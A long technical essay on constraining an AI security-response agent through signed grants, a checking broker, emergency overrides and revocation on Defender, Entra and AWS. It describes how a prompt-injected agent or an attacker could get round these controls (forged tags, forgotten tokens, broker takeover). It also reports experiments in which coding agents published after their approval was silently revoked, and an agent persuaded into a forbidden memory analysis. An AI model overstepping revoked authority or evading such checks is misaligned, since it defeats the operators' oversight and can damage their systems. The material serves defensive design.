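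There is some evidence of how approval fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some cases involved both). The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often people approve carelessly when nothing goes wrong.

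A prompt for WS-201 should therefore describe the effect as well as the command. It could state that one employee in accounts will lose network access, that the endpoint product judged a program on the machine malicious at 10:22, and that the sign-in came from WS-140. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an approval applies only to the exact call the person saw and expires if unused. The issuer should run the admission rule before requesting approval, so that an attacker can't flood the analyst with requests about accounts that only had a failed sign-in.

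*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. So a company shouldn't make an extension automatic just because analysts have always approved it. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The issuer should record each refusal and reject further requests for the same entity unless there is new evidence.

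The company can also check whether its analysts still read requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse. It also suggests occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal, which the system blocks before it takes effect. If an analyst takes two seconds to approve a test proposal to isolate a healthy print server, they probably have too many requests to review.

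### Emergency override

Ransomware that spreads by itself might reach 60 workstations in ten minutes. The budget would run out after the first few, and the analyst would face dozens of requests. For such cases, the company needs an emergency override that lets a person enlarge the list without applying the admission rule or the budget.

Only a few named people should be able to use the override, such as the head of the response team on duty and a deputy. They should sign in with a hardware key, from accounts that the response agent can't reset or disable. The agent shouldn't be able to request an override, because an attacker who can influence the agent could then get one just by making the situation sound desperate. Requiring a second person's approval would cause the delay that the override is meant to avoid, but the issuer can notify a second person immediately and let them cancel the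 override.

The override should still produce a grant. The head of the team might choose "isolate" for all 140 workstations in the sales department for 15 minutes. The issuer turns the department into 140 identifiers, leaves out protected assets, sets a matching action limit and signs a new version. The broker checks requests against it as usual. The broker shouldn't have a setting that turns this check off, even when the issuer is down, because an attacker could then remove the agent's limits by disabling the issuer. If the issuer fails, analysts have to isolate machines by hand.

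Before the override takes effect, the issuer records who ordered it, the reason, the hosts, the actions and the end time. This record can use Muruaga's log design, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries doesn't break it, so the company can detect that only if it also stores the latest hash somewhere else. Muruaga's system blocks every action when it can't reach the log, which would let an attacker prevent the override by taking down the log server. With a second log outside the company's main network, the override can still be recorded and take effect.

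The override ends after 15 minutes and nobody can renew it, so another 15 minutes requires a new order with a new reason. Anyone on the security team can end it early, since stopping it by mistake does less harm than leaving it on by mistake. When it ends, the issuer writes a version of the grant without the 140 workstations and runs the admission rule on the ones the agent isolated. Any that pass can stay on the list, and an analyst decides what to do about the rest. If the company uses the override every month, its ordinary budget is probably too small.

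## Making security products enforce the list

A grant by itself has no effect on a security product. Microsoft Defender checks only the access token that comes with an isolation request, so it would isolate a machine even if no grant included it.

To isolate a machine, a program needs a token with the Machine.Isolate permission. If the program gets its token with a user's credentials, the user's role must also include "active remediation actions", and the user must have access to the machine through its device group, a set of machines that an administrator defines. Microsoft's documentation lists neither condition for a program that signs in as an application, without a user. Yet Microsoft recommends signing in as an application and describes this as the method for background services, which most response agents are. In Microsoft's setup instructions, an administrator selects "Isolate machine"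 from a list of permissions, but there is no step for choosing which machines the program may isolate.

pwahlmueller (2024), in *Defender for Endpoint permission for part of Devices*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, asked whether an application's permission could cover only some machines. Nobody in the thread knew of a way, and pwahlmueller thought it was impossible. A forum thread from 2024 is weak evidence, but the current documentation agrees with it.

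Microsoft is moving its customers to a single permission system, Unified RBAC, between late September and December 2026, but the change probably won't help (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft, administrators assign the system's roles to users and security groups. Device groups will continue to work as they do today, according to a copy of the notice on itelio's website. The invented company should therefore assume that an agent with an application token can isolate any of its 4,000 hosts.

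### Limits that products offer

A commenter in the forum thread suggests signing the automation in as a user who has access to only one device group. For incident 4417, an administrator would create an account for the agent in advance, along with a device group for machines with the tag (an attached label) "contain-now". When the issuer writes the grant, it also tags WS-112 and WS-140, and Defender moves both machines into the group. The agent then signs in with its account, and Defender should refuse an order to isolate any machine outside the group.

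This works only if the administrator also restricts access to the other groups. Microsoft's *Create and manage device groups* explains that a group is open to all users until an administrator assigns specific user groups to it. The same is true of the default group, which contains every machine that no rule matches. If the administrator leaves one group unrestricted, the agent can isolate every machine in it.

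Defender also puts each machine in only one group, the highest-ranked one that matches it. The incident group needs the top rank, so WS-140 leaves the accounts department's group until the tag is removed. During that time, a support team with access only to the department's group can't manage WS-140, and the machine uses the incident group's setting for automated responses. If WS-140 is involved in two incidents, it can belong to only one of the two incident groups.

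A group's rule can match hosts by name, domain, tag or operating system, but the documentation doesn't mention permanent identifiers. Listing WS-112 and WS-140 by name would avoid the need for tags, but names can change, and a rule accepts at most ten names. Each change to a group's configuration may also take several minutes.

For accounts, Microsoft's cloud directory, Entra ID, has administrative units, which can contain users, groups and devices. An administrator can assign a role that works only on a unit's members. According to Microsoft, such a role can cover resetting passwords and blocking sign-ins. The unit for incident 4417 would contain j.ortiz. Adding a group to a unit doesn't give the role's holder power over the group's members, so if someone added the accounts department's group by mistake, the agent still couldn't reset everyone's password there.

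Microsoft also allows an application to have a role limited to one administrative unit, but the application then needs permission to read the whole directory. The built-in roles are less precise than a grant. A Password Administrator can reset passwords, while a User Administrator can manage almost everything about an account. If the agent may reset j.ortiz's password and disable m.haddad's account, the company needs two units with different roles. If both accounts were in one unit, the agent could also disable j.ortiz's account.

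Most roles limited to a unit can't reset another administrator's password. Microsoft says this is to prevent an elevation of privilege, because whoever resets a powerful account's password can sign in to it. If the attacker takes over an administrator's account, a person therefore has to deal with it, which the company would want for a protected asset anyway.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud platform, allows finer limits. A program there can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for it. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes session policies, which narrow these credentials when AWS issues them:

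```
session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy
```

A session policy can only take permissions away, and it can name a single resource, such as one virtual server. But AWS says its virtual server service, EC2, only partially supports limits on individual resources, so the company has to check whether each action it wants to use supports them. AWS policies can also refer to tags, for example by allowing an action on every server tagged "incident: 4417".

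| Product and mechanism | Smallest unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, application token | The whole organisation | No limit by device in the documentation |
| Defender, user token and device group | One device | Each device is in only one group, and changes can take minutes |
| Entra, administrative unit | One user or device | Built-in roles allow more than one pair of action and target |
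| AWS, session policy | One resource | Some actions don't support it |
| AWS, resource tag | One resource, if only one has the tag | Anyone who can write the tag can add resources |

### Who can write the tag

If a product uses tags to decide which machines the agent may isolate, anyone who can write those tags can change which machines are on the entity list. Microsoft says an administrator can tag a device in Defender's web portal, a program can tag it through the API, and a rule can tag it automatically. On Windows, Defender also accepts a tag from the registry, the database in which Windows stores its settings. The registry value is on the host itself, so anyone with administrator rights there can change it, including an attacker who has fully taken over a workstation.

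The attacker could use the registry to stop the agent from isolating a compromised machine. Suppose the company has a device group for machines that the agent must never isolate. The group matches machines tagged "critical" and ranks above the incident group. If the attacker writes the tag "critical" into the registry of WS-140, Defender moves the machine out of the incident group, and the agent can no longer isolate it.

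An attacker can also add healthy machines to the list. Many companies use central software to change registry settings on all their computers. An attacker who controls that software could write the "contain-now" tag on thousands of healthy workstations, and a hijacked agent could then isolate them all. Tagging one compromised workstation gains the attacker little, because the agent would only get permission to isolate a machine that should be isolated anyway.

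Microsoft describes a matching rule that checks a tag's text, not its source. A company using the rule could create a new random tag for each incident, which an attacker couldn't guess in advance. But Microsoft notes that all users can see tagged devices, so an attacker with access to the portal could copy the tag. An administrator or the issuer would also have to change the group's rule at the start of every incident, when time is short.

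Registry tags are also too slow. Windows machines send them to Defender once a day, or when they restart. If a script wrote the tag on WS-201 at 10:22, Defender might not receive it until the next morning, but the attacker reaches another host at 10:30. Restarting WS-201 would send the tag at once, but would also erase its memory, which investigators may need. The company would also be relying on a machine the attacker controls to report its own tag.

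The issuer should therefore write tags through the API. Microsoft recommends manual tags, set through the portal or the API, for temporary needs such as an active investigation. It says these tags may take some time to appear in the device list but doesn't specify how long. Tags assigned by a rule update about once an hour.

AWS has the same problem but a clearer remedy. One of its sample policies lets users do anything to virtual servers tagged with their name, but prohibits them from creating or deleting tags. AWS explains that without this prohibition, a user could take control of a server by tagging it with their own name. AWS says policies can also restrict which tags an identity may write. The company using the agent could let the issuer write only the incident tag and prohibit the agent from writing any.

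### A temporary role for the incident

The issuer can create a role for a single incident and name the targets in it, instead of changing which machines belong to a permanent group. On AWS, it would create a role for incident 4417, write the permitted actions and servers into it, give the agent temporary credentials for the role, and delete the role when the incident ends.

However, AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* says a new or changed role takes several seconds or longer to take effect, because the change has to spread through AWS's systems. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* adds that changes to the tags used for access control also take time to spread, and advises against making such changes in parts of a program that must work without interruption, which surely include the response to an attack in progress.

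A session policy avoids the wait. An administrator creates one broad role long before any incident. When incident 4417 opens, the issuer takes on that role, passes a session policy that lists the servers in the grant, and hands the resulting credentials to the agent. The policy takes effect at once. To add a server, the issuer requests new credentials with a longer policy. The issuer has to take on the role itself because session policies are optional, and an agent that could take on the role could leave the policy out.

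The maximum policy length limits how many servers the list can include. AWS allows 2,048 characters and applies a separate limit to the compressed form. A virtual server's full identifier is over 60 characters long, so the policy can list fewer than 30 servers. That is enough for incident 4417, but not for an emergency override covering 140 machines, unless the policy refers to a tag instead of listing each one.

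In Entra, the issuer could create an administrative unit for the incident and give the agent a role over it with a start and end time, though time limits require a more expensive licence. But according to Microsoft, assigning a role at this scope requires the Privileged Role Administrator role, which can also assign far more powerful roles. The issuer would then have a credential more dangerous than the agent's original standing authority. Assigning the agent's role in advance and filling the unit with a rule based on a user attribute would avoid this. However, as with a tag, anyone who can edit the attribute could change which accounts the agent can act on, so they would have to be trusted.

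Companies that sell access software have shown temporary access working on servers. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent investigates a production server for a security analyst. The software created a certificate and a local account on the server for each session, then removed the account afterwards. The analyst had a command line on the server 37 seconds after starting in a web browser. In tests of its judgement, the model consistently refused to read the file with the server's password hashes, but after a few attempts it agreed to analyse a process's memory, which was also off limits. The policy on the server blocked that command.

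HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* describes a similar example, in which an agent diagnoses and repairs a broken web service. The agent can open sessions only to the servers it needs. The software creates one temporary account for the diagnosis and, after a person approves the repair, another for the repair. Each company describes a single demonstration of its own product, and neither reports any attack on the access software. The approach suits work that requires an agent to log in to a server. The agent isolates WS-140 by sending an order to Defender, without logging in to the workstation, so a temporary account there wouldn't help.

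### A broker that checks every request

The remaining approach keeps the broad credential but gives it to a broker instead of the agent. The company registers the broker as an application with the Machine.Isolate permission and gives it whatever credentials it needs for the directory and the cloud. The agent has a grant and its own identity, but no credential that a security product accepts.

The software used to build agents usually doesn't include such a check. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular agent toolkits, and found no limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. None of the three is presented as an authorization system. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, met some of the paper's requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi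 work for a company that sells a product in this area, and they ran only LangGraph, relying on code or documentation for the others.

At 10:20, the agent asks the broker to isolate WS-140. The broker handles the request as follows:

1. It runs the permission test on the grant, and the request passes.
2. It looks up host-71c4 in a table that the issuer maintains and finds the identifier that Defender uses for WS-140.
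3. It raises the count of used actions from one to two.
4. It writes a new request to Defender, attaches its own token and sends it.
5. Defender replies with a record of the action, which the broker stores along with the grant's identifier.

```
from the agent:  isolate host-71c4, grant-8c41

to Defender:     POST /api/machines/{Defender's ID for WS-140}/isolate
                 {"Comment": "Incident 4417, grant-8c41, response-agent-2",
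                  "IsolationType": "Selective"}
```

The agent must not supply Defender's identifier, because it could then put host-71c4 in the part of the request that the broker checks and another machine's Defender identifier in the part that the broker forwards. If the table has no match or multiple matches for host-71c4, perhaps because somebody reinstalled the machine, the broker refuses the request and alerts an analyst. Accounts need the same care, since j.ortiz may have different identifiers in the company's own directory and in Entra, and a reset in only one directory might leave the attacker with access to the other.

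The broker also fills in the remaining fields. Selective isolation can leave Outlook and Teams working, and the company's rules, rather than the agent, should determine whether it does. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents, goes further and requires a new authorization decision whenever any argument of a call changes. An isolation call has so few arguments that the broker can set them itself.

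A minute later, the agent notices the sign-in to WS-201 and asks the broker to isolate that machine too. The endpoint product hasn't yet flagged the program there, so nobody has extended the grant. The broker finds no pair for WS-201 and sends nothing to Defender. It records the refusal and returns an error with an instruction to request an extension. The count stays at two. The same happens if a planted instruction makes the agent ask to isolate the healthy file server FS-09, except that a request to extend the grant to FS-09 would also fail.

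*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker for changes to cloud systems. Once a request has passed the checks, the broker creates a short-lived credential that covers only that change and uses it once, instead of using a broad token for each call. It refuses the request if neither the platform nor the broker can enforce every condition in the permission. The invented company's broker could do the same on AWS with a session policy for a single server. For Defender, it has to use the broad token because an application can't request a narrower one.

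### When a component fails

The broker should refuse requests when it can't reach the issuer, just as it does when it can't look up the incident's current version. The broker that He and Yu describe also refuses requests when it can't reach the service that tracks revocations. An issuer outage also stops extensions, because nobody can sign them, so the company should run the issuer at two separate sites.

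The company can relax this rule a little by having the issuer send the broker a signed status message every 15 seconds. The message would list current versions and revoked grants, and the broker could rely on it for up to a minute, so a brief network fault wouldn't interrupt the response. But a grant that an analyst has just withdrawn might keep working for up to a minute if the attacker cuts the connection at the right moment. That delay seems acceptable for isolating a workstation, but probably not for disabling svc-backup.

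If Defender doesn't respond, the broker should report the failure and drop the request. A request left in a queue could go through an hour later, after the grant has expired and WS-140 has been cleaned. A crash is harder to handle because the broker may be unable to determine whether Defender received the order. He and Yu's broker then treats the permission as used unless it can prove that nothing happened. For containment, the broker can first check in Defender whether the machine is already isolated. Isolating it again does little harm, but resetting j.ortiz's password a second time would invalidate the one the employee has just received.

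When the broker itself is down, the agent can't contain anything, and analysts have to work in Defender's portal with their own accounts.

### Comparing the three

| | Groups and tags in the product | Temporary role | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A set of hosts or accounts, with the same actions for all | Named actions and resources, if the product supports them | Each pair of action and target, plus the number of actions |
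| Delay in adding a target | Up to several minutes in Defender | Seconds for a new AWS role, almost none with a session policy | Almost none once the issuer has updated the grant |
| Products covered | One, set up separately for each | Mainly cloud platforms and servers | Any product with an API, but each needs its own connection |
| If an attacker controls the part that sets the limit | Can add any machine to the group | Can create or widen roles | Can use every credential the broker has |

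Of these, only the broker can enforce the whole grant for incident 4417, including the action limit and the null approvers on FS-03 and svc-backup. But it is extra software that the company has to build or buy, and it has the worst entry in the last row. A small company that runs everything on AWS might do better with session policies alone.

### Concentrated authority

Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, makes the main objection to brokers in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He argues that a proxy that attaches credentials to requests concentrates the agent's authority rather than removing it. At the invented company, someone who took over the broker could isolate all 4,000 hosts and lock all 5,000 accounts without a grant.

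The company had that problem already, because the agent had the same credentials. Unlike the agent, the broker reads only a few fixed fields and has no language model, so it is much harder to trick. Dantuluri and Sundi's test version took about 160 lines of code, short enough for a person to review thoroughly. But the objection is right that the risk increases if separate agents used to handle workstations, accounts and cloud servers, because an attacker who once had to take over three programs to get everything would now have to take over only the broker.

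Thakker lists ways such proxies go wrong, and each suggests a protection. If a proxy attaches its credential to any request, it becomes a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that somebody with fewer rights can trick into using them. The check against the grant is meant to prevent this. If the proxy stores its secrets on the same machine as the agent, a hijacked agent may be able to read them, so the broker needs its own server, which neither agent can log in to. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, the product's logs don't show which agent made a request. The broker therefore puts the agent's name in the comment, though a separate application for each agent would be more reliable.

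Thakker also recommends giving the proxy only the privileges it needs and a list of permitted destinations. The company can split the broker into three programs with different credentials, so that a flaw in the program that isolates machines doesn't expose the directory. Each program needs network access only to the issuer, the log server and one product.

The products' own limits are also useful here because they still apply after an attacker has taken over the broker. If the broker signs in to Defender as a user, the company can put domain controllers in a device group that this user can't access. Analysts then have to use the portal to isolate a domain controller. The drawback is that the broker needs a user account, even though Microsoft recommends application sign-in for services. In Entra, a role limited to an administrative unit protects most administrators' accounts in the same way.

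The company should also regularly compare Defender's record of isolations with the broker's log, using a program that runs outside the broker. An isolation that appears only in Defender's record came from either an analyst or someone who got around the broker's checks.

There is little evidence on how well brokers resist attack. Dantuluri and Sundi tried 11 attacks on the design of their own broker and sent it 200,000 forged or altered tokens, and it accepted none of the tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked helper agent could take 1.5 actions on average with the broker, and all 8,100 without it. The 1.5 is the average size of the task they assigned to the helper, so the figure confirms that the code works as designed but doesn't measure security in a real company. If an attacker could pass as the agent that the broker had issued a token to, the attacker could use that token. He and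 Yu, like Dantuluri and Sundi, assume that nobody has taken over the broker, so neither paper helps estimate how likely a takeover is.

### No other path to the product

This protection depends on the agent having no way around the broker. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) draws a multi-agent system as a graph, with a line from each program to every action it can request. A line is guarded if the tool that performs the action first checks for proof of authorization. The response agent's line to isolation through the broker is guarded. An old Defender token would give the agent a second, unguarded line to the same action, because Defender doesn't check for a grant. An attacker could then bypass the broker by planting an instruction to use that token.

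He and Yu state the same condition for their design, which works only if the cloud platform rejects changes from anyone except the broker. Defender accepts any valid token with the right permission, so the company has to keep such tokens away from the agent.

Finding the ways an agent could get around the list takes some searching. The agent's old application secret may still be in a configuration file or a script, like the token that the agent at PocketOS found. The SIEM may automatically isolate a host whenever somebody adds a certain tag to an incident, and the agent may be allowed to add tags. Software that installs updates on all workstations can usually also disconnect them from the network. An agent with permission to register applications in Entra might be able to give itself a new credential.

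The company should first list every user and application with permission to isolate machines, and revoke the agent's permission. It should then delete the agent's old secrets, though tokens already issued will keep working until they expire. Finally, it can block network traffic from the agent's server to the security products, so that a forgotten token can't be used from there. In Okta's demonstration, the agent's computer could reach the production servers only through the gateway.

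Analysts still need emergency accounts with direct access for when the broker fails. He and Yu keep such accounts outside the agent's path, with separate sign-in and logs. At the invented company, keeping them separate also means that analysts shouldn't use them on any machine where the response agent can run commands, because a hijacked agent could take over an open session.

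## Expiry, revocation and the undoing of actions

Once the agent cannot bypass the broker, it can contain a host only while a grant allows it. The grant for incident 4417 expires at 11:00, but the reason for it may disappear much sooner, for instance if the alerts turn out to come from an unannounced penetration test. The company then needs to revoke the grant, which means ending it before it expires. It also needs a plan for the hosts that the agent has already isolated, because they stay isolated after the grant ends.

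### What should end a grant

Expiry is the only ending that still works if everybody forgets about it, because the broker just compares the time in the grant with its own clock. Most of the others depend on a signal from a person or another program:

| Event | Who sends the signal | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The expiry time passes | Nobody | The broker refuses every request under the grant |
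| An analyst closes the incident | The SIEM, with the analyst's name | The issuer revokes the grant |
| The SIEM merges the incident into another | The SIEM, through the status "redirected" | The issuer stops renewing the grant until an analyst confirms that the response continues |
| An entity no longer belongs on the list | The analyst who withdraws the verdict | The issuer writes a new version, and the broker refuses the old one |
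| The agent has used all its permitted actions | The broker, which keeps the count | The broker refuses further containment |
| Somebody suspects the agent itself | An analyst, or the broker after repeated refusals | The issuer revokes all the agent's grants and stops serving its identity |

Because a merger doesn't mean that the attack is over, the old grant can run until 11:00.

If a planted instruction has taken over response-agent-2, every grant the agent holds is dangerous, including those for incidents unrelated to 4417. The broker is well placed to detect this because refused requests pass through it. One refusal is weak evidence, since a healthy agent may request WS-201 a minute before the issuer adds it. Ten requests in a row to isolate domain controllers are a good reason to suspend the agent and call an analyst.

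An attacker also has a reason to end grants, because a false closing signal stops the containment. The issuer should therefore accept these signals only from sources that neither agent can write to, and a report from the investigation agent shouldn't be enough. The rule can be looser for people. Any analyst should be able to revoke a grant without anyone else's approval, just as anyone on the security team can end an emergency override. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes a similar arrangement for vendors with temporary access to a customer's account, which either the person who requested the access or an administrator can end early.

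### How long a revoked grant keeps working

A signed grant is a self-contained token. The receiver can check its signature, expiry time and permissions without contacting anyone, which makes the check fast. But revoking the token doesn't change its contents, so a revoked token still works until it expires unless the receiver checks with the issuer or the issuer notifies the receiver.

Suppose an analyst closes incident 4417 at 10:10, ten minutes after the grant began:

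```
time left = token lifetime - age of the token at closure
          = 60 - 10 = 50 minutes
```

If the issuer gives the agent five-minute tokens and replaces each one as it expires, the newest token has at most five minutes left when the incident closes, and an average of two and a half minutes if incidents close at random times. The issuer must stop issuing new tokens at closure.

| How the receiver checks | Longest use after closure at 10:10 | Exchanges with the issuer in an hour |
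|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no contact with the issuer | 50 minutes | 1 |
| 5-minute tokens, no contact with the issuer | 5 minutes | 12 |
| Status message every 15 seconds, trusted for up to a minute | 1 minute | 240 |
| Question to the issuer on every call | Only actions already under way | 1 per request |

Even in the 50 leftover minutes, a hijacked agent could act only on the entity list.

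Short token lifetimes make an agent more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer fails for six minutes during an attack, an agent with five-minute tokens loses its authority in the middle of the response. Microsoft tried shortening access token lifetimes for its own services and found that this reduced reliability and made the user experience worse without eliminating the risk.

Checking on every call whether access has been revoked leaves the least time for revoked access to be used, but large platforms avoid it because they handle so many requests. According to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by a security company, Microsoft considers an extra round trip for every request too much overhead. The invented company can check every time because its response agent may take only six actions in an hour.

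### Revoking a token and asking about it

OAuth has one standard for asking the issuer to revoke a token and another for letting the receiver find out that it has been revoked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the request to the issuer. The client sends the token and its own credentials to a revocation address. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, invalidates the token, and replies with the code 200. It sends the same reply if the token was already invalid, because the result is the same for the client. If the reply is 503, the client must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

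This standard lets a client revoke its own token when it has finished with it. A well-behaved response agent can use it to end its grant early, but a hijacked agent won't, and an analyst can't use it to revoke the agent's token. The issuer therefore needs its own revocation command for analysts, which the standard allows. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a message that would let a security incident tool request the revocation of all of a user's tokens. The message doesn't distinguish between incidents, so it would suit containing j.ortiz better than ending one grant. The proposal is an Internet draft rather than a standard, and its February version was due to expire on 29 August 2026.

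Revocation reaches the receiver only if the receiver has some connection to the issuer. Lodderstedt and colleagues contrasted self-contained tokens with tokens that only refer to a record held by the issuer. The receiver has to query the issuer to find out what a reference permits, and the response also shows whether it has been revoked. For self-contained tokens, they suggested either a short lifetime or some additional channel, which no standard defined at the time.

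The broker's query to the issuer follows Richer (2015), *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662). At the invented company, the broker would send the grant to the issuer and prove its own identity. The issuer would check the signature, the start and expiry times, whether the grant has been revoked, and whether this broker may use it. The reply has one required field, "active", which is true or false. Richer advised against giving a reason with "false", so that outsiders can't learn about the issuer's records. But the broker isn't an outsider, and it needs the reason because the agent should fetch a new version if the grant is outdated and stop if it has been revoked. The company can reasonably depart from Richer's advice.

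The standard allows the receiver to store the answer for a while. If the broker stores "active" for 60 seconds, a revoked grant can work for 60 seconds more. Richer suggested that highly sensitive environments turn this storage off, though doing so increases traffic. An issuer could also publish a list of revoked tokens for receivers to fetch, much like the status messages above. ERNW mentions that a draft standard for such lists expired without adoption.

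### Delays on Microsoft's and AWS's platforms

The company controls its own issuer and broker, but not the platforms behind them. Entra ID supports neither the revocation standard nor introspection, according to ERNW. Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation (CAE) instead. When an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its sessions, Entra sends an event to services such as Exchange. The service then rejects that user's tokens even though they haven't expired, and the user's software has to request a new one from Entra.

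Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate effect but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Because it relies on these events, it lets tokens in such sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the usual hour. Changes to group membership and access policies can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, though Microsoft has reduced this to two hours for some policy updates. A company therefore shouldn't rely on removing an account from a group to cut off access quickly.

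ERNW measured the delays for four services, three times for each event. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW treats these figures as indications only. The bigger limitation is coverage, since only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could read supported CAE. Whether CAE covers a token also depends on what kind the requesting software asks for, so an attacker with a stolen refresh token (a long-lasting credential for getting new access tokens) may be able to ask for an ordinary one.

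CAE covers even less for programs that sign in as applications. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph and responds only when the application is disabled, deleted or rated high risk. The isolation call described earlier goes to Defender's own interface, so if the company suspects the broker and disables its application in Entra, a Defender token that the broker already holds will probably work until it expires. Closing an incident is not an event in either list, so the company has to end the grant itself.

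The same lag weakens containment. After the agent resets j.ortiz's password, an attacker with an ordinary access token can keep using it for up to 90 minutes, according to ERNW's figures, so an analyst who closes incident 4417 an hour after the reset may do so too early.

On AWS, temporary credentials last an hour by default, and customers can extend this to 12 hours. An administrator can revoke a role's sessions earlier. AWS then attaches a rule to the role that denies all actions to anyone who took on the role before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it. The extra 30 seconds allow time for the rule to spread.

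AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the rule affects everyone using the role. If the issuer uses one broad role for all incidents, as in the session-policy design, closing incident 4417 this way would also interrupt every other response. AWS also documents a way to deny a single session, which fits better. That denial doesn't affect anyone who assumes the role again afterwards, which is another reason only the issuer should be able to assume it.

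| Platform and event | Delay according to the provider |
|---|---|
| Entra, account disabled, service with CAE | Nearly immediate to 15 minutes |
| Entra, service without CAE | Until the token expires, an hour by default |
| Entra, change of group or access policy | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy updates |
| AWS, sessions of a role revoked | Allowance of about 30 seconds |
| AWS, nobody revokes the sessions | 1 hour by default, up to 12 |

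### Between the check and the action

Even if the broker checks the grant with the issuer on every call, permission can be withdrawn between the check and the action. Suppose the broker checks at 10:20:00 and the issuer replies that the grant is active. At 10:20:01, an analyst withdraws the verdict on WS-140. At 10:20:02, the broker sends the isolation order to Defender, and some seconds later the workstation loses its connection. Each program worked correctly, but the agent isolated a machine it no longer had permission to isolate. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

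Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes making the check part of the action. The program that makes the change also checks the authority for it, in one indivisible step, so no revocation can slip in between. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization and lists five conditions that must hold at that moment:

| Condition | Meaning | For isolating WS-140 |
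|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission covers exactly this effect | The grant includes the pair and hasn't expired |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission are still true | The endpoint product still judges the program malicious |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | Investigators have copied the machine's memory, if the rules require it |
| Binding | The action is the one that somebody approved | The order names WS-140 and isolation, nothing else |
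| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this line of work | The incident is open and the agent isn't under suspicion |

All five must hold for the same justification. Suppose analyst A approves isolating FS-03 under version 3 of the incident. The evidence changes, and analyst B approves it again under version 4 but then withdraws the approval. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for current evidence finds A's approval and B's evidence and isolates FS-03, although nobody now approves that on the new evidence. The issuer could make this mistake when it copies old entries into a new version of the grant. It should store the evidence behind each approval and request approval again if that evidence has changed.

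Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all for faults since fixed, from three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In one OpenClaw case, for example, an approval for one machine allowed a command to run on another. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when somebody rewrote a script that a user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and the selection can't show how common such faults are. As the larger group illustrates, even a fresh grant doesn't help if the broker forwards a different target from the one it checked.

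An experiment tested what happens when a coding agent's approval is revoked during a task. The agents had to fix two old bugs in a software library, test the repair and publish it. After an agent had read that it could publish to production, the release service silently withdrew that approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ran both tasks twice. All 12 revoked publications went through when the service checked only that the files were consistent, and none did when it also checked the approval as part of publishing. In 11 of the 12 blocked runs, the agent then followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test area for which it had separate permission. In the other run, it stopped.

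The first of these results follows from the design, because nothing else would have stopped the agents. The more informative result is that none of the three models looked up the approval again before trying to publish, even though the instructions named a command for doing so. Their code also passed its tests, so a company that measured only success would have counted the unauthorised publications as good work. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, rarely got as far as publishing.

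Telling the agent when a grant ends helps prevent unauthorised changes. In a separate set of 18 invented tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs when it got no signal, and in one when a notice told it what had changed. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number fell from 30 to none. With only a status command available, GPT-5.6 Sol usually used it and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 often didn't use it and made 22. The issuer should therefore notify the response agent when a grant ends. The broker must still check that the grant is valid, because it may be revoked after the agent last checked.

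The check adds little time. Compared with a simpler authorization program using the same evidence, Santos-Grueiro's version added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the decision and, on average, less than a millisecond to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. The delay would not be noticeable during containment, since isolation alone took 12 seconds at QNET.

The harder problem is that Defender doesn't read grants, so the company can't put the check inside the step that isolates the machine. Santos-Grueiro has a partial answer for systems in which one service gives approvals and another makes the change. The approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. Revoking the original approval doesn't cancel the reservation, so the reservation can outlive the approval by up to its own lifetime plus a small allowance for clock differences. The lifetime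 must still be long enough for requests to finish. In one test with 16 simultaneous requests from a single program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, even though they concerned different targets, but nearly 99% finished within a second.

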